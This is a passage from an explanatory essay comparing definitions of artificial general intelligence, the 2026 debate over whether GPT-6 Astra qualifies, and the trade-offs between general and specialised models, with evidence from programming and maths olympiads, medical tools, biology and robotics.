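People also disagree about what counts as part of the system. For example, GPT-6 Astra has two ARC-AGI-3 scores, and which one people quote depends on whether they count the harness as part of Astra. The problem gets worse when a company has several models. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra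 only formalised and verified it. OpenAI's models could together find and formalise the proof, but that doesn't mean Astra could do both.

Some researchers also want to know what goes on inside the system. Subasioglu and Subasioglu distinguish human-level intelligence (thinking as well as people do) from human-like intelligence (thinking the way people do). A system could have either without the other. Goldfeder and colleagues set aside the question of whether a system has experiences because no test could settle it.

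Finally, the definitions disagree about physical work. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested that a machine should be able to go into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue that a mind doesn't need a working body. Their example, according to Erika Johnson's account from the University of California, is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech without anyone thinking him less intelligent. This is a good argument about intelligence, but it doesn't help a system without a body meet a definition based on jobs, since Hawking could not have worked as a nurse.

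### Four test cases

The table below applies six definitions to four cases. GPT-6 Astra represents current frontier models (the most capable ones available), because most of the argument in 2026 has been about it. The last case is an ordinary adult, for whom the table ignores the word "artificial" in the definitions. The table omits Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence because it has no pass mark.

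| Definition | AlphaZero's training method | AlphaZero's trained chess network | GPT-6 Astra | An ordinary adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No. It does no work until someone runs it, and then it produces a player of one game | No. It only plays chess | Unsettled for computer work, and no if manual work counts | No. Nobody outperforms other people in most occupations |
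| *Levels of AGI*, "competent": matches the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks | No. There is nothing to grade until it has trained a network | No. It is superhuman but narrow | Depends on the list of tasks | No. Outside their own trade, most people are unskilled, which is the "emerging" level |
| Ten abilities of a well-educated adult: 100% on all | No. It can't take the tests | No. It can't take the tests | Probably not. GPT-5 scored 57%, and there is no newer official score | No. Full marks require more than a college degree |
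| Legg's minimal AGI: does the cognitive things people can typically do | No | No | Not yet, judging by Legg's forecast | Yes, by definition |
| Hassabis's AGI: has the full range of human abilities, including the best | No | No | No. It still fails some ordinary computer tasks | No. Nobody has every talent |
| Learns every skill people can learn, as efficiently as they do | No. It needed 44 million games to learn chess | No. It has finished learning | Efficient in small games, but unproven for "every skill" | Efficient, since people set the standard, but no one could learn every skill |

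AlphaZero meets none of the definitions, either as a method or as a trained network, but the reasons differ. The chess network fails because of what it can't do. The method fails the last definition because it learns so slowly, though a definition based on learning can at least be applied to it.

The first cell for Astra is marked "unsettled" because the available scores don't show whether it meets the Charter's definition. AGI Society lists results that OpenAI reported at launch: 72.6% on a test of computer use, 59.3% on a test of realistic office work and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with many steps. None of these results compares Astra with people who do such work for a living. Completing 41% of workflows could be far below what an employer needs or close to what a new employee manages.

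The last column shows that an ordinary adult meets only one of the six definitions. The other five require more than a single person can do, even though the usual reason for believing general intelligence is possible is that people have it.

### No free lunch

A more radical view is that nothing could pass. The mathematical case for it starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. In the version for learning, all methods do equally well on average at predicting cases they haven't seen if every possible pattern is equally likely.

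Suppose that every day is either sunny (S) or rainy (R). Two forecasters know the weather on Monday and Tuesday and have to predict Wednesday's. Ann always predicts the same weather as on Tuesday, and Bob always predicts the opposite. There are eight possible sequences:

| Monday to Wednesday | Ann | Bob | Chance if weather tends to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | right | wrong | 1/4 |
| SSR | wrong | right | 1/12 |
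| SRS | wrong | right | 1/12 |
| SRR | right | wrong | 1/12 |
| RSS | right | wrong | 1/12 |
| RSR | wrong | right | 1/12 |
| RRS | wrong | right | 1/12 |
| RRR | right | wrong | 1/4 |

If all eight sequences are equally likely, Ann and Bob are each right half the time. So is anyone else, whatever their method, because sun and rain are equally likely on Wednesday after any Monday and Tuesday. In the last column, each of the two sequences with the same weather on all three days is three times as likely as each of the others. Ann is then right with probability 1/4 + 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/4 = 2/3, and Bob with probability 1/3.

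Ann does better only because her method contains an assumption that happens to suit the weather. The theorem therefore rules out a learner that beats every other on every possible problem but, as Hernández-Orallo's reply implies, not one that is good at nearly all the problems people actually have.

### The argument that people are not general

Yann LeCun, a co-author of the Goldfeder paper, helped to develop the sliding pattern detectors that AlphaZero uses. The paper mainly argues that human intelligence is specialised. Evolution made people good at what their survival depended on, such as moving around and planning, but not at echolocating like bats. People overestimate their generality because they can't perceive what they are missing. The paper's example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. A fairly simple program can beat him, so Goldfeder and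 colleagues consider him good at chess only by human standards.

They conclude that existing definitions fail in one of three ways. Definitions that cover every computable task are infeasible, because a learner that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have practically none for each. Definitions that use people as the model are inconsistent, because they call something general that isn't. Others are impossible to assess. (The Charter's sentence is in their table of failures twice, with a different fault each time, and one of the entries credits it to the *Levels of AGI* paper.)

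Instead of AGI, they propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and to do useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns.

Hassabis and LeCun argued about this publicly in December 2025, when Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, as Legg and Hutter defined it, covers every computable environment. Hassabis meant that a brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), so it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

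Hassabis is right that these are different ideas, but "enough time, memory and data" makes his version too easy to satisfy. Deep Blue's hardware could also have run any program with enough time and memory, and nobody thinks this made Deep Blue general. The relevant measure is how much a person can learn in a lifetime. The paper's reply is based on this measure and argues that, under realistic limits, people can handle only an "infinitesimal fraction" of possible problems.

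That fraction is a poor measure, though, because nearly all possible problems have no pattern to learn. A task with ten yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has 1,024 combinations of inputs, so there are 2^1,024 ways of assigning answers to them, which is more than 10^308. Almost all of these can be learned only by memorising the whole list, and being bad at that is no real limitation.

Chess is a better example for LeCun's side, because it has plenty of structure that computers use and people miss. Human ability therefore has gaps even among problems worth solving. Still, Carlsen can hold a conversation and could learn a new card game in an evening, and his chess program can do neither. Most people who call human intelligence general are only making a comparison like this one.

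SAI also has some of the faults that Goldfeder and colleagues find in other definitions. It leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful, so two testers could disagree about whether a system qualifies. Measuring the speed of learning requires someone to choose the tasks and account for what the system already knew, and Chollet's formula had the same difficulties. Goldfeder and colleagues say that SAI is closest to Chollet's definition, and they object mainly to his use of the word "general" and of people as the benchmark.

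They anticipate the complaint that this is only semantics, and reply that semantics matter when a term describes the goal of a whole field. They have a point about the goal, since a developer who aimed only to match people would have no reason to build a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a system is useful partly because people can't predict those shapes unaided.

### Generality relative to a mix of tasks

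Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns the dependence on tasks into mathematics. Instead of "A is an AGI", Majumdar writes

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ is the probability of meeting each task, Π is the way of scoring performance and B is a budget of computing power, memory, time and so on. The statement is true if A meets nine conditions. One is breadth: A must reach a pass mark on a large enough share of tasks drawn at random from μ. Others include adapting to a task after limited practice, learning faster because of earlier tasks, and coping with small changes.

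The first theorem is that the same system can be an AGI under one mix of tasks μ and not under another. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, then compares a world containing only the first with a world containing only the second. Neither world has any variety, so succeeding in one hardly makes a system "general", but a more realistic example leads to the same conclusion. Suppose a system must succeed at 90% of tasks to count as an AGI, and it can do everything except find its way round a building on video. If such tasks make up 4% of the mix, the system succeeds at 96% and passes. If they make up 15%, as they might for a delivery company, it succeeds at 85% and fails.

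Majumdar also argues that "arbitrarily small" changes to the mix can cost a system its status as an AGI, but the proof covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the definition allows, which is 10% here. The system that fails 4% of the time would keep its status until navigation tasks had replaced more than about 6% of the mix. Only a system already at the limit would be as fragile as Majumdar suggests.

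A later theorem concerns someone who can choose the mix of tasks freely. The lowest average score they can give a system is its score on its worst task, because they can fill the whole mix with that task. This is the minimum rule again. If a system scores above the pass mark on its worst task, it passes under every mix, and the claim that it passes depends only on which tasks are on the list. The theorem therefore shows how a claim about AGI could be independent of the mix, although Majumdar takes it to mean that none can be.

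Oddly, one of the nine conditions requires that tools raise the system's average score by a set amount, so a system that earned full marks without them could never count as an AGI.

The paper's last main result uses Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour that some programs have and others lack. So no perfect AGI detector can exist, and a system cannot determine with certainty whether it is AGI by inspecting itself. Testers can still collect strong evidence about a particular system, as they do for other software, even though no method can verify every program.

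### The claims of 2026

In a February comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues, four researchers at the University of California San Diego, argued that by reasonable standards we have "artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). For general intelligence, they require breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no person has either.

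Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The Turing-test tier includes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a 2025 study, people talking to GPT-4.5 took it for a human 73% of the time, more often than they judged real humans to be human. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier consists of revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues held that models had already passed the first two tiers and that the third is more than we ask of a person. Since then, results such as the Navier–Stokes proof have made the third tier look less remote.

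If an ordinary adult has general intelligence, a definition of general intelligence that nearly every adult fails is flawed. But it is less clear that the same standard applies to AGI. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that the comment treats general intelligence and AGI as the same.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that strong benchmark results don't amount to general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues had redefined the term. They say that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that definitions based on economic work came later. This history is too simple, because Gubrud's 1997 description of AGI already included replacing people in industry. They also cite Legg and Hutter's formula as a formal definition of AGI, but it was a definition of intelligence. Their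 objection that results on familiar tests are weak evidence of ability on unfamiliar tasks is better supported.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu criticise the tiers because each is evidence only if its tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and combining several doubtful tests doesn't make them sound. They cite models that had mastered ARC-AGI-1 but scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2. Models have since almost solved ARC-AGI-2 too, so the example now shows instead that a failure on a new test can reveal a real weakness that lasts only a year or so.

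*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* tests a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. The economic family gave no verdict because that would require evidence of AI replacing workers. The evidence was from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are less useful than the overall finding that the same facts produced different answers under different definitions.

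The argument reached a wider public when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said at the launch that people looking back in a few years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and that it "might be about this model". He also said he personally thought OpenAI was there. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally claim AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise.

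A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared on X that "AGI has arrived". He had made a similar claim earlier in the year, but then he only required an AI agent to create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. According to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, he had also recently called the term effectively meaningless, and his September post promoted Nvidia's chips. Readers therefore can't tell what he was claiming about Astra, though none of this shows that he was wrong.

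Marcus made that complaint in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, calling the announcement an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He prefers a list of ten tasks he drew up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of AGI. He thought Astra could do one or two. The list is at least definite, but almost everyone would fail it too, because it includes Nobel-calibre scientific discovery and prize-winning books.

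The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and a journal on the subject, tried to settle whether Astra is an AGI by comparing it with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These include Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, a test in which a robot goes through university as a student, and a test of whether a machine could do the jobs people get paid for. Nobody has tested Astra on several of these. For the imitation game, the society could point only to results from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, the society concluded that the published evidence does not yet establish that Astra is an AGI. That conclusion leaves open whether Astra would pass the tests it has not taken.

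The same article reports that the research firm Forrester called Astra an early form of "competent AGI" because it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Forrester's analysts also said its learning lasts for only one session and its collaboration is unreliable. Someone who thinks AGI requires lasting learning could accept all these findings and still reject the label.

Even the people who made the term popular disagree. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet. Goertzel uses Astra and says it only does faster what he could do himself and lacks a creative spark. The three apply different criteria, with Agüera y Arcas looking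 at breadth, Bach at efficiency and Goertzel at originality, but they hardly disagree about what the models can do.

### How wording changes a forecast

In November 2026, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that minimal AGI would exist before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a panel's forecasts for a different milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) expected it in 2047.

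One person could consistently believe both forecasts. Legg's milestone is a system that can do what people can typically do, while the panel's is a system that beats nine out of ten lawyers, nine out of ten actuaries and so on. Requiring this in "every" occupation also makes the panel's milestone much harder to reach. Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and AI has a 99% chance of meeting the standard in each by a certain year. If the chances were independent, the probability of meeting it in all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Progress in one occupation usually comes with progress in others, so the true probability would be higher, but the milestone still wouldn't be reached until AI met the standard in the last occupation.

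Wording does not explain the whole gap. Legg is one person, and he co-founded a company that is trying to build AGI. The panel answered in April and May, before stronger models came out in the autumn.

A large 2023 survey of AI researchers, cited in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, isolates the effect of wording better. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The two milestones should arrive at nearly the same time, but the forecasts were 69 years apart.

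A forecast is therefore useful for a decision only if it predicts the milestone the decision depends on. A government planning to retrain office workers needs to know when AI will be able to take over whole occupations, and Legg's 65% is not a forecast of that. Both dates are far too late for a school deciding whether to set essays as homework, because AI has been able to write a typical pupil's essay for years.

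### Whether to drop the term

Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with SAI, and Majumdar would allow the term AGI only if its tasks, scoring and budget are specified. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is less concerned, because he thinks the vagueness grows only as the target gets near. A traveller a thousand miles from a mountain range can easily point towards it, and has to ask exactly where the mountains begin only on reaching the foothills.

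The test cases partly support Irving. Neither AlphaZero entry counts as AGI under any of the six definitions, so in 2018 people could call AGI a distant goal without agreeing on what it was. The definitions give different answers for Astra because it is close enough to AGI for their details to matter.

The ordinary adult is harder to fit into this view. People haven't moved any closer to the target, yet the definitions have always disagreed about whether an ordinary adult would qualify, because some compare a system with one person and others compare it with everyone. The period of disagreement may also be very long. If minimal AGI arrives in 2027 and the panel's milestone in 2050, people will argue for 23 years about whether AGI is here, just when those writing laws and contracts or making investments most need an answer.

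Replacing "AGI" with "SAI" would not remove the choices behind the word, since SAI also needs a list of tasks and a comparison with people. AGI still works in everyday conversation as a rough name for a range of abilities, but it works less well in contracts. OpenAI and Microsoft's vague AGI clause caused them little trouble in 2019, when neither could have claimed that AGI was near, but by 2026 they had moved to fixed dates.

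## Why build one general system instead of a model for each task

Developers can have good reasons for building general systems without agreeing on what AGI is. A company with forty problems to solve could train a narrow model for each, or it could train one model on a very wide range of material and adapt it to each problem. The choice affects how much the company pays, how much data it needs and how it handles new problems.

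### Sharing the cost of training

A general model is expensive to train, but its developer pays that cost once and can spread it over many tasks. Say that a specialist model for one task costs S to build. A general model costs G, plus a smaller amount, a, for adapting it to each task, which might mean writing instructions, collecting some examples and testing the results. For n tasks, the specialists cost nS and the general model costs G + na. The general model is therefore cheaper when

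n > G / (S − a)

Suppose, for illustration, that each specialist model costs $10 million (S), a general model costs $500 million to build (G), and adapting the general model to each task costs $0.5 million (a). The general model is then cheaper above 500 / 9.5 = 52.6 tasks. At 53 tasks, the specialists would cost $530 million and the general model $526.5 million. A developer with only three tasks, like DeepMind with AlphaZero's three games, would pay $30 million for specialists and $501.5 million for a general model.

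Running costs can reverse the result, because a large network does more arithmetic for every answer than a small one. If each use of the general model costs d more than the same use of a specialist, and people use the system u times for each task, the threshold becomes

n > G / (S − a − ud)

The table assumes that d is half a cent.

| Uses per task | Extra running cost per task | Tasks needed before the general model is cheaper |
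|---|---|---|
| none | $0 | 53 |
| 100 million | $0.5 million | 56 |
| 1 billion | $5 million | 112 |
| 1.6 billion | $8 million | 334 |
| 2 billion | $10 million | never |

Above 1.9 billion uses per task, the extra running cost exceeds the developer's savings on training, and adding tasks increases the loss.

The gap in running costs can be very large. MedGemma is a family of small medical models from Google, and *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* puts the computing cost of one version at a 500th of that of the most expensive model it was up against. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) lists further costs of generality, including memory, delay and dependence on large data centers, and argues that most applications need a model that is only good enough for the job. It proposes choosing the model with the highest value of

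P / (E + λC)

where P is performance on the task, E is energy use, C is economic cost and λ sets how much the cost matters. Taken alone, the ratio can favour a useless model. One that is right 40% of the time at a total cost of 0.5 scores 80, while one that is right 95% of the time at a cost of 2 scores 47.5. A buyer would have to discard every model below the required standard first, and then compare costs.

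The break-even calculation also assumes that each specialist is trained from scratch. If a developer can make one for $2 million by fine-tuning a published model, the threshold rises from 53 tasks to 334, but someone else must already have paid to build that general model.

### Borrowing from tasks with more data

Many useful tasks have few training examples. A hospital may have only a few hundred labelled images of a rare eye disease, while the internet has billions of ordinary photographs. A network trained on the photographs can already detect edges, textures and shapes, so it only has to learn from the medical images which shapes indicate the disease.

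*Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) compared general and medical models that process both images and text. Researchers gave both kinds the same light fine-tuning on medical images, then scored each model by how often it ranked a diseased case above a healthy one. On PAPILA, a set of eye images, the best general model reached 86.7%, against 81.3% for the best medical model and 67.3% for the second-best. Across all the tests, the general models were ahead by about 5 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from 1 point behind to 11 points ahead, so the overall lead could be chance. Matching the medical models is still a good result for models that were not designed for medicine.

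Training on one task can also make a network worse at another, as when a network that had learned Diagonal Hex went on to lose every game of ordinary Hex. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a similar problem in a scientific model with a trillion weights, whose developers found that general and scientific training data could conflict. They put a different standing instruction in front of each kind of example so that the network could learn to treat the two separately. Developers therefore have to manage how they add data from other tasks, because the extra data doesn't automatically help.

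### Problems nobody listed

A company can train a specialized model only for a task it knows about. People ask chatbots about tax forms, rashes and broken dishwashers, and no developer could list every topic in advance.

A model trained for one task can treat two situations as the same if the difference never matters to that task. Software trained only to find fractures, for instance, might represent a chest X-ray with a tumour exactly as it represents one without, which does no harm until someone uses it to look for tumours. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a theorem that a general model with no avoidable error matches every specialist on the specialist's own task, and beats it as soon as the work includes a distinction that the specialist dropped.

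The theorem's result depends mostly on the condition about avoidable error. Real networks have limited capacity and training, and a general one spreads both over many tasks, which is the core of LeCun's case for specialisation. The theorem shows what a specialist risks by ignoring differences, but it can't show that any actual general model performs better than a specialist.

The 2025 paper *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?* compares one general model with specialist networks on three tasks that involve outlining structures in medical images. The specialists did better on easy images in all three. On hard images of polyps and breast tumours, the general model still worked where the specialists failed badly, and the researchers suggest that it had learned broader ideas of what an object and a boundary are. In the third task, which needed very fine detail, the specialist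 did better on hard images too.

The polyp and tumour results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers defined a hard image as one on which a particular specialist had failed. Similarly, almost any student will look better than a classmate on the exam questions that classmate got wrong. The results show that the general model doesn't fail on the same images as the specialist, but they don't show which handles unusual images better overall.

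### Work that mixes skills

Few jobs consist of a single task. To discharge a patient, a doctor may have to read a scan, check the new drugs against the old ones, decide on a follow-up and explain it all in a letter the patient can understand. With a separate model for each step, someone has to pass the results along, and information can go missing each time. If each of five handovers preserves everything important 97% of the time, about 86% of cases (0.97⁵) get through all five with nothing important lost.

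Specialized models tend to be weaker on tasks that require combining information. *PsychiatryBench* tests language models on psychiatric tasks. MedGemma, a medical model, averaged 78.5%, close to the 80.2% of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on chains of linked questions, while the best general models reached about 96%.

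One argument for separate models is that people can check each step. If a hospital uses five models to get from a scan to a letter and the letter is wrong, it can find out which model made the mistake. A single model that goes straight from scan to letter may leave no record of where the error occurred, though a developer can partly fix this by asking the model to write down its intermediate results.

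### One improvement, many uses

When a developer improves a general model, every product built on it can benefit. A company with forty specialized models has to improve them one at a time, and some will fall behind.

In *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, the medical model Baichuan-M2 scored 0.552 on one of the two main measures, against 0.500 for Qwen 2.5, the general model it was built from. Qwen3, a newer general model, scored 0.559 without any medical adaptation. On the other measure, Baichuan-M2 still led Qwen3 by 0.476 to 0.413. The *Medmarks* researchers expect that repeating the medical training on the newer model would give further gains, but someone has to do that work every time a new general model comes out.

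Faults spread the same way. If an update makes the shared model worse at arithmetic, the accounting product and the homework product both get worse at it on the same day. Companies that depend on a general model often keep using an old version until they have tested the new one, so they also get its improvements later.

### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an unusually clear comparison of specialised and general systems, using three OpenAI models that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI made the second model, o1-ioi, by giving the first, o1, extra training on programming and a hand-designed contest strategy. The third, o3, was a later general model with no contest strategy and no instructions about how to search for solutions.

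The contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming competition for school students. Contestants have ten hours for six problems and may submit up to 50 programs for each. The strategy for o1-ioi worked like this:

1. Split each problem into the parts that the judges score separately.
2. Have the model write 10,000 programs for each part.
3. Have it write 256 test inputs, run all the programs on them and group together those that give identical outputs.
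4. Score each group, partly by how its programs do on the public tests, and submit programs from the best groups.

OpenAI tuned the scoring on problems from earlier years. For o3, the researchers simply had the model attempt each whole problem about 1,000 times and submitted the 50 attempts that used the most computation. The models also took part in simulated contests on Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for a rating.

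| System | Codeforces rating | Share of competitors it outperformed | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93% | not reported |
| o1-ioi, with its full strategy | 2,214 | 98% | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8% | 396 |

A gold medal needed about 360 points out of 600. Submitting 50 of o1-ioi's programs at random would have scored 156, and the hand-designed strategy added nearly 60 points to that. o3 scored far higher without the strategy, having learned some of the same techniques during training. When a fast program was hard to check, it often wrote a slow, simple one as well and compared their answers.

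This shows a general model overtaking a specialised one, but it doesn't isolate the effect of generality. OpenAI had trained o3 with far more computation than o1 and on newer data, and o3's training had included programming. Nobody tested a version of o3 with o1-ioi's extra preparation, which might have done better still. o1-ioi also beat the general model it came from by a wide margin. The comparison supports the conclusion that the gain from specialising didn't last long, because the next general model gained more. The improvement also carried over to ordinary software work. On a set of 500 real problems from software projects, o3's success rate was 22.8 percentage points higher than o1's.

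Developers with weaker models still find contest strategies worthwhile. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights OpenAI has published. They reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems by generating many programs, grouping them by behaviour and ranking the groups. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) breaks down the gains for another model. It scored 130 before any contest training, 280 after learning from worked solutions and 291 after practice with automatic scoring. Five rounds of correcting its own programs then added 177 points, more than all the contest training, and took it to 468, past the gold threshold of 438.3.

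### The mathematics Olympiad

AI for mathematics moved from specialised to general systems within a year. Two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together fell one point short of gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people first had to translate the problems into formal language for them. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds.

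In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general model, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Luong and Lockhart (2025) explain in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour time limit. An OpenAI model got the same score.

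DeepMind adapted Gemini, a general model, for the Mathematical Olympiad by giving it extra training on proofs, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some tips on tackling Olympiad questions. But The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language* cites DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh as saying that a version without the Olympiad material could also win gold with the same score. OpenAI describes its own model as a general reasoning system, though it released no details of the training.

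By 2026 the International Mathematical Olympiad had become too easy to separate general models from specialised ones. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a language model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote scored 42 out of 42. Huawei's did the same, and HotNews.ro's *Două modele AI au obținut 100% la cel mai prestigios concurs* (2026) notes that only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. An investor, Deedy Das, then tried the problems on three general models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and on one from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. All four got full marks. These four results are weaker evidence because, as Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) points out, AI agents graded them, while the Olympiad's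 organisers graded RedNote's and Huawei's solutions.

### Doctors' questions

The evidence from medicine is more divided, and some of it comes from people with a financial interest in the result. OpenEvidence is a language model that answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature. In June 2026, Eric Oermann and other researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published a study in which general models beat it. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the study compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and a second medical tool on 500 benchmark questions, graded by three AI models. After reviewers objected that the general models may have seen the benchmark answers in training, the researchers added 100 questions that doctors had really asked and had 12 doctors rate the answers.

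Soon afterwards, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They had 149 doctors compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions. Each doctor judged questions in their own specialty and didn't know which system had written which answer. The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +25 points, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro −2, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness.

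The source of the questions may be part of the explanation. Oermann's team took its real questions from a ChatGPT service for staff, and Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence. Each kind of system therefore won on questions that doctors had chosen to ask that kind of system, and doctors may well use the two for different things. One doctor told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model.

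That can't be the whole explanation, since OpenEvidence also won in the second study on questions from HealthBench, a benchmark on which it had lost in the first. AI models graded one study and doctors graded the other. But when Feng and colleagues gave AI judges the same comparisons as the doctors, the judges mostly agreed on which system was best, so AI grading doesn't obviously explain the reversal. GPT and Claude were also newer versions in the second study, which should have helped them, while Gemini was the same version in both.

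Both studies have raised questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence collected the data for the second and paid the doctors, although none of the authors work for it. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors it emailed finished the survey. The company accuses Oermann's team of wanting to build a competing product, while Oermann stands by the study and says the authors disclosed their interests properly. Neither study measured whether patients did better. For now, it is reasonable to conclude that a specialised tool can still beat leading general models at the job its makers tuned it for, but may lose that advantage when the questions change.

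A commercial tool and a general model also differ in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference explains a gap in their results. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* warns about this problem. In its evaluation, most medical models did no better than several general ones, but the general ones were often larger and newer, so the result isn't evidence that medical training is useless.

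*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a cleaner test by comparing a small Llama model with a medically fine-tuned version of it. The medical version did worse on both tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about specialist words. The fine-tuning seemed to make the network rely too heavily on the parts that respond to jargon, without changing its stored knowledge. In *Medmarks*, by contrast, medical models beat their general counterparts on most of the health datasets. Extra training on a subject can evidently help or hurt, depending on how developers do it.

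### Biology and robots

In its developers' tests, the general model Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.5 on 21 tasks, such as predicting how stable a protein is, while a specialist language model for biology averaged 39.2. Both models had trained on the same underlying data, though the developers had improved its format for their own model. The average somewhat overstates the general model's advantage, because two tasks account for nearly half of the gap. On one of them, the specialist scored 2.6 and Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.1. The specialist won four tasks, one of them by 29 points.

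The other general models in the paper did much worse on this kind of biology. GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0. So breadth and size helped, but only in a model that had also trained on the specialist data. The developers call Intern-S1-Pro a "specializable generalist", which fits this result.

Robots show the opposite pattern. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one shared model controlled a robot through 100 tasks and succeeded 27.2% of the time. When the researchers picked the best of several models for each task, most of them trained on only some of the tasks, success rose to 40.6%. They caution that part of the gain came from choosing the best saved version and settings for each task. They also chose the model for each task before the test, so the system is a "big switch" that would have no model assigned to a 101st task.

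### Where specialists still win

Specialized systems have the advantage when the task never changes, people do it very often, and a small gain in quality, speed or price is worth having. Chess is the clearest example. In early 2026, general models playing unaided were still far weaker than chess engines, and an engine such as Stockfish runs on an ordinary laptop.

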